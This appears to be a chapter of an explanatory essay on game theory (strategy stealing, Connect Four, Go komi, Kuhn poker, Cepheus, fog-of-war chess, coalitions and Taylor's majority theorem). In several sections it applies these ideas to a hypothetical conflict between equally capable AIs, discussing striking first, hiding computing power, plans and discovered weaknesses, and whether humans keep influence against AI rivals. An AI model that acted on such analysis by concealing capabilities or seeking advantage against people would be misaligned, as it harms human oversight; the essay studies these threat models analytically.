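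The result concerns the class as a whole, so a winning first move can still be easy to find in some of its games. In one, players claim lines between points, and the first to join every pair in a group of a given number of points wins. All first moves are equivalent by symmetry, so if the first player can win, any first move works, and the difficulty begins with the second move.

Bodwin and Grossman use a different form of the argument to prove a similar result for games like Chomp. The players take turns choosing a square of a chocolate bar and eating it along with every remaining square below it, to its left, or both. Whoever eats the poisoned square at the top right loses. Suppose the first player starts by eating only the bottom left square. If the second player has no winning reply, this was a winning move. If there is a winning reply, it removes a block that includes the bottom left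 square, so the first player could have won by removing the same block at the start. The first player can win either way, but the proof doesn't show which move wins.

Mathematicians sometimes find a strategy long after they know who wins. In the square achievement game, two players claim cells of an n × n grid, and the first to hold all four corners of an upright square of any size wins. Bacher and Eliahou had shown that every two-colouring of a 15×15 board contains such a square with four corners of the same colour. Draws are impossible on boards of that size or larger, so by strategy stealing the first player can win. But nobody had published a winning strategy, and on boards from 6×6 to 14×14 even the winner was unknown.

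*The Square Achievement Game on n × n Boards* (Reid, 2026) gives a single rule by which the first player wins on every board from 6×6 up, by their ninth stone at the latest. A separate strategy wins on the 5×5 board, and all smaller boards are draws. Reid checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

The rule uses forcing moves like those in gomoku. In this part of a larger board, X has built a plus shape, O has had to block twice, and it is O's turn:

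| O | X | a |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| X | X | X |
| O | X | b |

X can complete a small square at either a or b, and O can block only one of them.

In the transversal achievement game, the winner is the first to own n cells, no two of which share a row or column. Ranđelović had already proved that the first player wins on every board from 4×4 up, while the 2×2 and 3×3 boards are draws. *The transversal achievement game on a square grid* (Guan, 2026) gives a new strategy that wins in at most n + 2 moves, two more than the minimum. In both games, changing the board size can turn a draw into a first-player win but never into a second-player win, because having an extra stone can't harm a player's position.

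### Where the argument fails

In tic-tac-toe, an extra mark never hurts, but the game can end in a draw, so the strategy-stealing argument shows only that the second player can't force a win. On a 3×3×3 board, the game always has a winner, according to *On Hales-Jewett and Related Numbers* (2026), so the same argument proves that the first player can force a win.

The argument doesn't work for Connect Four, because an extra disc can hurt. It fills a square and lets the opponent use the one above. The second player can therefore have a winning strategy, and on some boards does. These are results of perfect play from a longer list by Tromp, in *John's Connect Four Playground*:

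| Board | 6 columns | 7 columns | 8 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 rows | Second player wins | First player wins | Second player wins |
| 7 rows | First player wins | Draw | First player wins |
| 8 rows | Second player wins | First player wins | Second player wins |

The standard board has six rows and seven columns. Adding a column gives the win to the second player, and adding a row instead makes the game a draw.

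Moving first can be a disadvantage, as in the reversed version of Connect Four, where whoever connects four loses. Steele and Larremore prove that the second player wins on the standard board by always playing directly on top of the first player's last disc. Each column has an even number of squares, so this move is always available. The first player then gets only odd rows and the second only even rows, which rules out vertical and diagonal lines. Before the second player can complete a horizontal line, the first player has already completed the one directly below it. The first player therefore loses by the 37th disc. On a board with seven rows and seven columns, the first player can win with a variation of this strategy.

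In chess, having to move can lose the game. Chess players call this zugzwang. This position shows a small part of the board, and all the other squares are empty:

| | d | e | f |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| **5** | | Black pawn | White king |
| **4** | Black king | White pawn | |

White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down, so the two pawns block each other. Each king protects its own pawn and attacks the enemy's. If it is White's turn, the white king has to step away because White has no other legal move, and Black captures the undefended pawn and goes on to win. If it is Black's turn, White wins in the same way. Either player would rather pass, but the rules don't allow it.

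Strategy stealing can't prove that White has at least a draw in chess, because White can't rely on an arbitrary first move being harmless. Almost nobody believes that the starting position is a zugzwang, though, and White scores better than Black in practice.

In Go, players place stones to try to control more of the board than the opponent, and they can pass. If neither side gets extra points, the second player, White, can't have a winning strategy, because Black could pass on the first move and use it. But the first move is worth several points, so organisers usually give White points called komi to compensate. If White gets 7.5 points, Black can still pass and take White's place in the order of play, but White keeps the points. The sides are no longer symmetric, so the argument doesn't rule out a winning strategy for White.

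### How small rule changes move the result

Fair komi is the number of points by which Black wins under perfect play. Van der Werf and Winands computed this number exactly for small boards in *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*. Black wins by 2 points on a 4×4 board, 20 on a 4×5 board and 25 on a 5×5 board, which Black controls entirely. On a 5×6 board, Black wins by only 4.

Larger boards require estimates from programs. Under Chinese scoring rules, KataGo, the Go program from the previous section, estimates fair komi at 9 on a 7×7 board, 10 on 8×8 and 7 on 9×9. Under Japanese rules, which count points slightly differently, each figure is one lower. These figures are unproven. On the 8×8 board, for example, White has some risky tactics that probably fail but could lower fair komi by several points if they worked, according to *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*.

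When both Go players are strong, a single point can change which of them is likely to win. On the 7×7 board, KataGo gives Black about a 95% chance of winning with a komi of 8.5 and about 5% with 9.5.

On the full 19×19 board, the forum thread *KataGo 7 komi self-play games* records 76 games that KataGo played against itself with a komi of 7. Black won 17, White won 32 and 27 were draws, so White scored 60%, counting each draw as half a win. With the same moves, a komi of 7.5 would have turned the draws into wins for White, giving White 78% of the games, while a komi of 6.5 would have turned them into wins for Black, giving Black 58%. KataGo might have played differently under another komi, however, and 76 games is a small sample. *What about the komi discussion, now that KataGo is coming* quotes an estimate by the older program Leela Zero that gives White a smaller advantage at a komi of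 7.5, 57% to 43%.

The swap rule avoids the need to estimate the value of the first move. One player makes the opening move and the other then chooses which side to play, much as one child cuts a cake and another picks a slice. In Connect Four, the second player would switch sides after an opening in the centre column but not after one in an outer column. The best opening would then be next to the centre, and the game would be a draw.

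In Hex, one side can force a win after any opening move. The swap rule lets the second player choose sides after seeing that move, so a perfect second player always wins. People can't calculate which side is winning on a full-sized board, so they open with a move whose value is hard to judge, and the game stays close in practice.

Gomoku players first tried to weaken Black directly. One rule keeps Black's second stone out of the 5×5 area around the first. According to Allis and colleagues, this reduces Black's advantage but doesn't remove it. In renju, a professional version of the game, Black also loses by making certain double threats or a line longer than five. *Quixo Is Solved* reports that renju is still a first-player win. Players later added a form of the swap rule that lets White choose colours after three stones are on the board.

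One rule can also decide which side most starting positions favour. In Collapsi, which Mark Ball released in 2025, the players lay 16 cards face up in a 4×4 grid and put a pawn on each of the two jacks. A pawn on a jack moves one space, and a pawn on any other card moves exactly the number of spaces shown. A pawn that moves off one edge comes back on the opposite side. After each move, the player flips the card the pawn started from face down, and neither player can use it again. A player who can't move loses.

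Collapsi involves no luck after the deal and cannot end in a draw, so the shuffle determines which player wins if both play perfectly. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (Young, 2026) finds that the first player can force a win in 77.7% of deals and the second player in the other 22.3%. Under an earlier rule, which let players choose to move one to four spaces on their first turn, the first player could force a win in only 37.5% of deals.

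Chess organisers worry more about draws. To break ties, they use Armageddon games, in which White has to win and a draw counts as a win for Black. White usually gets more time in return. If chess is a draw under perfect play, this rule makes it a win for Black. White won about 29% of the games ChessBase counted between players rated above 2600, so Black would have won about 71% under Armageddon scoring, though White would presumably have taken more risks if draws had been worthless. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* notes that it can be very hard to balance White's and Black's advantages in such games.

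The same paper proposes that White should lose if White causes a threefold repetition, while Black could still draw by repetition. In a program trained under this rule, White's starting advantage fell from about 0.22 pawns to between 0.009 and 0.013. When Stockfish played itself at equal strength, the rule reduced draws and helped Black more than White. Punishing both sides for repetition increased White's advantage, because Black relies more on repetition to avoid losing.

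The near-zero advantage is weak evidence, because the new program is much less developed than Stockfish. It also doesn't show that the rule would change the result of perfect play, since chess would remain a draw if White can hold a draw without repeating positions.

### Moving first in a conflict

In a conflict between two equally capable AIs, acting first is certain to help only if an extra move can never hurt and the sides are otherwise symmetric. Even then, if a draw or stalemate is possible, the strategy-stealing argument shows only that the side moving first can avoid losing.

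Many actions in a conflict would fail the first condition. An attack uses up weapons, can reveal a secret capability, and may leave the attacker less well defended. The other side can then respond to what it has learned, as a Connect Four player can use the square above the opponent's last disc. In the earlier bargaining example, striking first raised a side's chance of winning to 65%, but that figure was an assumption about how well surprise attacks work and didn't follow from the order of moves.

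Real rivals would usually fail to meet the second condition too. Two copies of one model might have different amounts of computing power or depend on different allies. Like komi, such a difference could outweigh the advantage of acting first.

A side with a winning first move would also have to find it. This can be extremely hard even when the rules are simple and everyone knows who should win, as in Hex. Vertex, the best gomoku program of its year, wasted the first move, and a superhuman AI could make the same kind of mistake.

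If both sides played almost perfectly, predicting the winner would require precise knowledge of the contest. An observer who thought a Connect Four board had eight columns instead of seven would predict the wrong winner. In a real conflict, an observer could misjudge either side's resources or options by that much without noticing.

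## Chance and hidden information between equal players

In chess, Go and Hex, both players see the whole board and nothing depends on luck. John von Neumann thought real life was different. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) quotes him as saying that it "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". Games with dice or hidden cards are closer to this. They still have a value, but it is an average result, so a perfect player can lose any single game, sometimes even to a beginner. When players have hidden information, perfect play usually has to be partly random, because a predictable player's moves would reveal it.

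### A bluffing game with three cards

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Alice and Bob each put 1 into the pot and get one card, which the other can't see. Alice either bets 1 more or checks (adds nothing). If she bets, Bob can call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot). If she checks, Bob can check too or bet 1, and if he bets, Alice has to call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses 2 when someone calls a bet, and 1 otherwise.

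Nobody should call with a jack, which always loses, or fold a king, which always wins. Bob gains nothing by betting a queen, because Alice would call with a king and fold a jack. Alice has several equally good strategies, and in the simplest she always checks first. The remaining decisions are how often Bob should bluff by betting a jack and how often Alice should call with a queen.

Suppose Alice has the queen and Bob bets. He always bets with a king. If he also bets with a jack one time in three, he has the king three out of four times he bets. If Alice calls, she loses 2 three times in four and wins 2 the other time, an average loss of 1. She also loses 1 if she folds, so both choices are equally good. If Bob bluffs more often, she should always call, and if he bluffs less often, she should always fold.

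Alice has to make Bob equally indifferent about bluffing. With a jack, he loses 1 if he checks. If Alice has the king, he loses 1 more by bluffing than by checking. If she has the queen, he does 2 better by bluffing when she folds and 1 worse when she calls. If she calls with the queen one time in three, his average gain against it is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1 = 1, which offsets the extra loss against a king. Bob also needs a reply in case Alice bets first. If he calls with a queen one time in three, she gains nothing by betting.

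| Alice's card | Bob's card | What happens | Alice's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | Bob bets and Alice folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Bob bluffs one time in three, and Alice calls a third of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | Bob bets, and Alice calls one time in three | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | Bob bluffs one time in three, and Alice calls | +4/3 |
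| King | Queen | Both check | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely, so Alice loses an average of 1/18 per hand. The game favours whoever has Bob's seat, although Bob wins only about 54% of hands.

Bob keeps this advantage even if Alice knows exactly how often he bluffs, as long as she can't tell which bets are bluffs. If he never bluffed, she could bet her kings, fold her queens to his bets and gain 1/18 a hand instead of losing 1/18. If he bluffed with every jack, she could call with every queen and gain 1/6 a hand.

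### How a computer solved a real form of poker

Heads-up limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Two players bet fixed amounts, each using two private cards and up to five shared ones. The game has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, too many for anyone to work out a balanced strategy by hand. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved it.

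They used counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays both sides and keeps a running total, called regret, for every action at every decision. Regret measures how much more the player would have won by taking that action there than by playing as it did. The program weights each result by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead to that decision. It then picks actions in proportion to their positive totals. If calling has a total of 6, folding 2 and raising −3, it calls three-quarters of the time, folds one-quarter of the time and never raises.

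In Kuhn poker, if Alice folded too many queens, Bob's regret for not bluffing would grow. Bob would bluff more, which would increase Alice's regret for folding, and she would start calling again. The two strategies can keep overshooting like this, but their averages over many rounds approach a Nash equilibrium.

Cepheus used a faster variant that resets negative totals to zero, so an action that did badly in the past comes back into use as soon as it does well. It went through the whole game 1,579 times, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers. Bowling and colleagues found they could skip the averaging because the current strategies were already getting close to perfect.

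They measured how close Cepheus comes to perfect play by calculating its exploitability, the average amount a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. For Cepheus this is 0.000986 big blinds (the basic unit of stakes) a hand. Their threshold for "essentially solved" was 0.001, which they based on a human lifetime of play. Someone who played 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day over 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) is about 5 big blinds for one hand and about 39,000 for the lifetime total. At the threshold, an opponent who never made a mistake would expect to win about 61,000 big blinds over that lifetime, which isn't quite enough to rule out luck with 95% confidence.

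Under near-perfect play, the dealer wins between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds a hand on average. The University of Alberta's 2011 program lost 0.008 big blinds a hand to Cepheus when they played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time. The dealer's advantage was therefore about eleven times as large as the difference in skill.

That 2011 program was still far from perfect, because the right opponent could have won 0.106 a hand from it. The 2009 version was more exploitable than the 2008 version (0.44 a hand versus 0.27), yet it lost less to Cepheus. Bowling and colleagues note that the best programs beat each other by tiny margins even though their exploitability varied widely. As with KataGo, a program can do well against strong opponents and still have a serious weakness.

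Programs later beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets. *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019) puts the game's size at more than 10^160 decision points and dates the superhuman results to 2017 and 2018. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the game's value only when there are two players.

### Dice without secrets

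In backgammon, two players race their pieces around a board by rolling dice. Nothing is hidden, so perfect play doesn't require bluffing or randomising. Programs can work backward as in tic-tac-toe, except that they average over the possible rolls wherever a player rolls the dice. Backgammon is too large to work out completely, so programs such as those *PureTD* (2026) describes use a neural network to estimate what positions are worth and average the estimates over possible future rolls.

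This averaging makes games harder to solve. In checkers, one good reply can settle a position, so a proof can ignore the others, but the value of a position in a dice game depends on every possible roll. Kaneko and Yamashita (2025) explain in *Strongly Solving 2048₄ₓ₃* that this rules out some of the usual shortcuts. They solved a small version of the one-player number puzzle 2048 and found that perfect play scores about 50,724 points on average. Hugh Sconyers has strongly solved hypergammon, a form of backgammon with three pieces a side instead of fifteen.

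For full backgammon, the best evidence on moving first comes from a program playing itself. *Rollouts of Opening Moves* reports seven months of calculation with the 2006 version of GNU Backgammon. Each opening move that was a serious candidate got up to 46,656 games, with every combination of the first three rolls equally represented. The player who moved first won 51.3% of games and gained 0.039 points a game on average. (A win is worth one point, or two or three if the loser is far behind. The figures leave out the doubling cube, which players can use to raise the stakes.)

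In backgammon, the luck of the first roll matters more than moving first. A player who starts with a 3 and a 1 wins 55.5% of games, while one who starts with a 4 and a 1 wins 49.8%. The player with the 4 and 1 still comes out slightly ahead in points on average, because their wins are worth two points more often than their opponent's are.

### Stratego and fog-of-war chess

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. There are over 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in hold'em, so the methods that worked for poker weren't practical. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepMind's program DeepNash, which reached expert level but lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship.

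*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger program, Ataraxos, which cost less than $8,000 to train. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, at both the full game and Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces a side.

Fog-of-war chess uses ordinary chess pieces, but players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Players get no warning of check, and whoever captures the enemy king wins. The best program is Obscuro, from Zhang and Sandholm's *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025). In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid report similar success at Generals.io, a real-time war game in which most of the map is hidden.

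| Game | Human opponent | AI wins | Draws | AI losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Barrage Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 31 | 5 | 14 |
| Fog-of-war chess | Top-ranked player | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Generals.io | One of the two strongest players | 189 | 0 | 67 |
| Generals.io | The other | 32 | 0 | 18 |

These programs are clearly superhuman, but all except Ataraxos at full Stratego still lose many games to people. Some of the losses probably come from mistakes, but others are unavoidable because a good player has to take risks without knowing what the opponent has.

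In one fog-of-war chess opening, White moves a pawn to c4 and Black answers with a pawn to d5, which opens a diagonal to the black king. White can now attack the pawn or move the queen onto that diagonal, where Black can't see it. Black has no move that deals with both threats. According to Zhang and Sandholm, White should usually bring out a knight and occasionally move the queen, and gains almost a pawn on average by mixing the two. If White moves the queen and Black guesses wrong, Black loses the king on the next move.

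Obscuro, an AI that plays Fog of War chess, played 10,000 games against itself, and ten of them ended in a loss within six moves. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these losses are consistent with perfect play, even though they look like the result of terrible blunders. An observer who saw only the result could wrongly conclude that the loser was a bad player.

Only 16% of those 10,000 games were drawn, although both sides were the same program. White won 49% and Black 34%. Some of the difference from ordinary chess comes from other rule changes, since stalemate is a win here and a lone king can still capture the other king. Still, the draws don't seem to be waiting for better play. Zhang and Sandholm repeatedly matched Obscuro against a copy with half as much thinking time:

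| Seconds per move | Score of the copy with more time | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 against 1/16 | 56.4% | 9% |
| 1/2 against 1/4 | 56.7% | 15% |
| 2 against 1 | 53.7% | 16% |
| 16 against 8 | 52.3% | 16% |

Giving Obscuro more time kept improving its results, but beyond half a second a move it hardly changed the number of draws. This suggests that most games between near-perfect players would also have a winner, but doesn't prove it, because Obscuro may have weaknesses that more time doesn't fix.

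When copies of Obscuro played each other, White, which moves first, scored 57.5% overall. By the Elo formula, that is an advantage of about 53 points, slightly more than Obscuro gained by thinking for 16 seconds a move instead of 2.

It also takes skill to randomise well. Obscuro randomises among at most three moves, and it often plays the one it rates best. When Zhang and Sandholm removed these limits, the new version scored only 30% against the original. They attribute this to brief fluctuations in its calculations, which gave it some chance of playing bad moves.

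### What secrets are worth between equals

In Kuhn poker, we can calculate the exact value of spying. Suppose Alice secretly sees Bob's card while he plays the equilibrium strategy. She can bluff when he has a queen, fold when he has a king and call every bluff. Her average result rises from a loss of 1/18 to a gain of 1/3, an improvement seven times as large as Bob's advantage from acting second.

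If Bob knows that Alice can see his card, he stops bluffing and calls more of her bets when he has a queen. Her gain then drops to 1/9, so two-thirds of her profit from spying depended on Bob not knowing about it.

Two equally skilled players can get very different results if one has better information, so both have reasons to look for information and to hide their own. Ataraxos does both. Players who faced it told Sokota and colleagues that its moves made its pieces unusually hard to identify. It also used bluffs that people consider too risky, though it used some common ones less often than people do. And it saved more of its Scouts for late in the game. Scouts are weak, but they can cross the board in one move and reveal the piece they attack.

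A bluff can work even when the opponent is just as clever. In one of Obscuro's games against itself, White captured a piece with an undefended bishop. Black could have taken the bishop, but that would have risked its own queen, because Black couldn't see whether White's queen was protecting the bishop and couldn't have found out by being more intelligent.

Two equal AIs might hide how much computing power they have, which of the other's weaknesses they have found, or when they plan to act. If they are copies of one model, each also knows how the other thinks. This knowledge gives neither an advantage if both play an equilibrium strategy and keep their random choices private. For example, a player gains nothing by knowing that its opponent bluffs one time in three. But if one copy could predict the other's random numbers, it could tell the bluffs from the real bets. Zhang and Sandholm similarly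 point out that in fog-of-war chess, an opponent who can predict a player's moves can in effect see all of that player's pieces. Fearon argues that secrets also make a settlement harder to reach.

### How long luck can hide an advantage

Suppose one player gains an average of 0.05 units a hand, and the standard deviation of a single hand is 10 units. Over N hands, the player's expected gain is 0.05N and the standard deviation is 10√N. The better player's chance of being ahead is barely above 50% after one hand and only 58% after 1,600. After 160,000 hands, the expected gain is 8,000 units, twice the standard deviation of 4,000, and the chance of being ahead is about 98%.

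The number of hands grows with the square of the difficulty, so halving the advantage makes the match four times as long. The same calculation gives these figures for the games above:

| Advantage | Average gain per game or hand | Standard deviation | Games or hands until the gain reaches two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White in fog-of-war chess (win 1, loss −1) | 0.149 | 0.90 | 146 |
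| Bob's seat in Kuhn poker | 0.056 | 1.18 | 1,800 |
| First move in backgammon | 0.039 | 1.37 | 4,900 |
| Dealer in limit hold'em | 0.089 | 5 | 12,700 |
| Cepheus against the 2011 program | 0.008 | 5 | 1.6 million |
| Perfect opponent against Cepheus | 0.001 | 5 | 103 million |

According to the University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group's *General Information* page, 5 big blinds per 100 hands is a significant win rate in limit hold'em, but it takes about 50,000 hands to be 95% confident that such a result isn't luck. Real matches are rarely that long. Playing each deal twice with the seats swapped reduces the number of hands needed, because both players get the same good and bad cards.

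Luck also makes it hard to tell who the good players are. When Bowling and colleagues let visitors play Cepheus online, the highest scorers were more likely to be the luckiest players than the most skilled. The researchers therefore ranked players on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half. On that test, even the top fifth lost 0.087 big blinds a hand.

Two exactly equal players who take turns in the better seat each have an expected gain of zero, but they seldom finish level. In the first example, one of them would be more than 4,000 units ahead after 160,000 hands about a third of the time. The total gap tends to grow as the match gets longer, even though the gap per hand shrinks.

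### A conflict fought only once

A long match lets both sides play from every seat and gives the more skilled side time to pull ahead, but a conflict fought only once does neither. If two equal AIs fought a single decisive battle, the result would depend on who had the better starting position and who got lucky. Even a much more skilled side could lose a single battle. Obscuro, for example, lost one game in five to the top human player.

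Rivals can influence how much luck matters. A losing side should take gambles that a winning side would avoid. In a game against the top human, Obscuro was behind and sent its queen on a long hunt for the enemy king, leaving its own king undefended. If the human had known this, they could easily have stopped the attack or captured Obscuro's king, but they didn't know, and Obscuro won.

A long match also gives players time to learn. Niemeijer's 20 games were spread over three weeks, and Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt, so finding one weakness could have helped Niemeijer win several games. A single conflict leaves no time for this, so a rival might not be able to exploit a predictable AI unless it had studied that AI beforehand or was a copy of it.

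Counting battles can be misleading, because luck averages out only if the battles are independent. If one AI happens to find a decisive technology first, that luck may decide every later battle.

Luck can also have permanent effects when the loser of a round has less to fight with in the next. Suppose Alice has 30 units and Bob has 10, and they bet one unit at a time on a fair coin until one of them has everything. This takes 300 tosses on average, and Alice wins 75% of the time, which matches her starting share of the units. In the strategy-stealing argument, humans with 99% of all resources could expect to keep 99% of all influence. If the contest worked like this coin game, they would have a 99% chance of ending up with all of it and a 1% chance of ending up with none.

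## Three or more players: coalitions and kingmaking

In a two-player zero-sum game, a perfect player gets at least the game's value on average, whatever the opponent does. In a game with more players, a perfect player has no such guarantee, because the others can act together. Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a finger game in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*.

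Alice, Bob and Charlie each hold up one finger or two. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. When all three choose at random, they are in a Nash equilibrium and each averages zero. But suppose Bob and Charlie secretly flip a coin before each round to decide what they will both hold up. Alice is then the odd one out half the time and pays 2 each time, so she loses an average of 1 a round. She is still playing her equilibrium strategy, and no other strategy would do better.

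In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but players who change together may gain. The minimax theorem still applies if Alice treats Bob and Charlie as a single opponent, but it guarantees only that she won't lose more than 1 a round on average. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that success in such games depends on influencing the other players and adapting to them.

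### Dividing 100 by majority vote

Suppose the three now have 100 to divide by majority vote. Any two can take everything. Alice and Bob might agree on 50 each, but Charlie can offer Bob 60 to change sides, and then Alice can make Charlie a better offer.

| Proposal | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 0 | |
| Second | 0 | 60 | 40 | Bob and Charlie |
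| Third | 50 | 0 | 50 | Alice and Charlie |
| Fourth | 55 | 45 | 0 | Alice and Bob |

This can go on forever, because in any division at least one player gets something, and the other two can vote to share that player's money between them. The core of a game is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members by acting together. Here the core is empty, whereas in the earlier example of two rivals bargaining to avoid a war, it contained every split that gave each side at least 40.

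Skill doesn't determine the winner either. Three perfect negotiators dividing a sum of money have the same options, so before the talks begin, each can expect a third of it on average. But if two of them make a deal that lasts, the third gets nothing, even though it made no mistake.

Resources can also matter less than they seem to. If Alice and Bob have 49 votes each and Charlie has 2, any two of them have a majority, so Charlie is as useful a partner as Alice. But if Alice gains two votes from Bob, she has 51 and doesn't need a partner.

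Charlie can decide the result even when he has no chance of winning, which is called kingmaking. Suppose the rules bar him from receiving any money, and Alice and Bob each vote to take all 100. Charlie's vote then decides which of them gets it. If Alice and Bob are equally good at persuading him, his choice may depend on an old grudge or on whom he spoke to last. *Elimination Game*, by the GitHub user lechmazur, builds kingmaking into a contest between language models. The models vote each other out until two remain, and the eliminated models choose the winner, so a finalist may need votes from models it betrayed.

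### How repetition can hold an alliance together

An unstable arrangement can last if the players expect to deal with each other again. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) gives the example of Ann, Bella and Carol, who have one room for two people. All three would rather share than live alone, but Ann's favourite roommate is Bella, Bella's is Carol and Carol's is Ann. Whichever two share, one of them would rather live with the person left out, who would agree.

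If they choose again every month, a threat can keep Ann and Bella together. If Bella leaves to live with Carol, Ann and Carol will live together from the next month on and Bella will live alone. Living with a favourite is worth 3 a month, living with the other person 2 and living alone 1. Bella would gain 1 this month by leaving and lose 1 in every later month, so she stays if all the later months together matter to her at least as much as this one.

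Ali and Liu find that secret payments can undermine threats to punish a breakaway group. When everyone can see who pays whom, the other players can single out one member of the group for punishment. If the group can share its gains in secret, its members all have the same interest in leaving, so they are much harder to split.

### How much a majority can guarantee

Christiano's argument that people with 99% of resources could keep 99% of influence relies on a theorem by Jessica Taylor. Taylor studied games in which players divide a fixed total under rules that treat them alike. Each player's share can depend on everyone's choices and on facts that nobody knows.

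Taylor's first theorem is that in some of these games any majority can take nearly everything. Suppose each player names a number from 1 to 100, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. If Alice and Bob secretly agree on a random number, Charlie has a 1% chance of naming it too. If he does, he gets a third of the prize, so his expected share is 1/300. No strategy can guarantee a minority its fair share in every game of this kind.

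The second theorem shows that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure that fraction of the total on average. For example, half of the players can secure half of the total, and two-thirds can secure two-thirds. The coalition has to know the other players' policies (how likely they are to choose each action) but not which actions they will actually choose.

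For k = 3, suppose six of nine players form a coalition against the other three. The proof has three steps:

1. The six split into two groups of three.
2. Each group follows the same policy as the three outsiders but makes its own random choices.
3. Three groups of equal size are now playing in the same way under rules that treat everyone alike, so each expects a third of the total. The coalition contains two of the groups and expects two-thirds.

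If there were only two outsiders, the coalition could form two groups of two and let its other three members do anything. Together, the outsiders would still expect no more than either group, so at most a third.

The coalition doesn't need to be better organised than its opponents, because its members only have to coordinate within groups no larger than the outsiders' own. But copying a policy is harder in the real world. Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources depends on factors such as location, so a coalition would have to adapt the outsiders' policy to its own circumstances.

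A majority that isn't exactly one of these fractions can get less than its share. Suppose five players each pick red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays 1, and the smaller group splits the money. If two allies always pick different colours, they beat the other three together, even when the three see the allies' choices first:

| What the other three pick | Total for the two allies | Total for the other three |
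|---|---|---|
| All the same colour | +3 | −3 |
| Two of one colour and one of the other | +½ | −½ |

Two of the three can copy the allies by picking different colours, and that pair also gains ½, while the last player has no partner and loses 1. The pair would do better to keep its ½ than to share that loss, so this majority also has a reason to break up.

If each of the five players starts with 1, the three can secure only 2½ of the total of 5. They make up 60% of the players but get 50% of the total, which is the share Taylor's theorem guarantees to a coalition with at least half. In larger versions of the game, a coalition of just under two-thirds may also get only half.

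If each player counts as one unit of resources, a side with 99% of the resources can secure 99% of the total, but one with 66% may secure only 50%, and one with 49% may secure almost nothing. The guarantee in Christiano's argument is therefore strong in the lopsided case he describes, provided that the majority stays together, but much weaker for a small majority.

### What communication between allies is worth

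Some allies can coordinate every move, while others can only agree on a plan and then have to act separately. Buck and colleagues calculated how much this difference matters in several games. It is decisive in the finger game, where Bob and Charlie gain nothing from their alliance if each flips his own coin, because they match only half the time.

If the odd one out instead receives 1 from each of the others, Bob and Charlie no longer need to coordinate during play. They can agree once that Bob will always show one finger and Charlie two. Alice then always matches one of them and loses 1. If the players choose between rock, paper and scissors instead, and nobody pays when all three differ, a fixed plan gets the allies most of the benefit. Bob always plays rock while Charlie picks paper or scissors at random, and Alice loses at least ½ a round on average.

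| Game | Alice's average if nobody cooperates | If the others only agree on a plan | If the others coordinate every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers, odd one out pays | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Fingers, odd one out is paid | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, odd one out is paid | 0 | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Guts poker, one round | 0 | 0 | −0.0056 |

In Guts, each player puts 1 into the pot and gets a hand, then all players simultaneously decide whether to hold or drop. A player who holds alone takes the pot. If several hold, the best hand takes the pot and each of the others who held pays an amount equal to it. In the three-player equilibrium, each player holds with about the best 29% of hands.

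In most rounds, two allies who coordinate hold slightly more often than this. In about one round in eight, one of them holds with any hand while the other holds only with a very good one. They have to agree in secret on which rounds these will be, or they lose their advantage. Even with the agreement the advantage is tiny, so cheats hurt an honest player much less in one round of Guts than in the finger game.

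Allies may not need to communicate during the game to coordinate every move. They could share a secret list of random numbers beforehand and use it to make matching choices. Two copies of one AI might already have such a list if their random number generators started from the same seed, but a third copy could have it too.

### Why profitable alliances fail to form

Potential allies also have to trust each other. In one of Hughes and colleagues' examples, three players each pick red or blue. If all three match, they split the prize equally. Otherwise, the two who match split it and the third gets nothing. Suppose Charlie always picks red. Alice and Bob could both pick blue and get half each, but if only one of them does, that player gets nothing, while picking red guarantees at least a third. Programs that learned by trial and error settled on picking red, so each got a third.

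Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with three players and two actions. In 54% of them, a player who stuck to a fixed policy could put the other two in a dilemma of this general kind, where they would benefit from an alliance but greed or fear discourages them from forming one.

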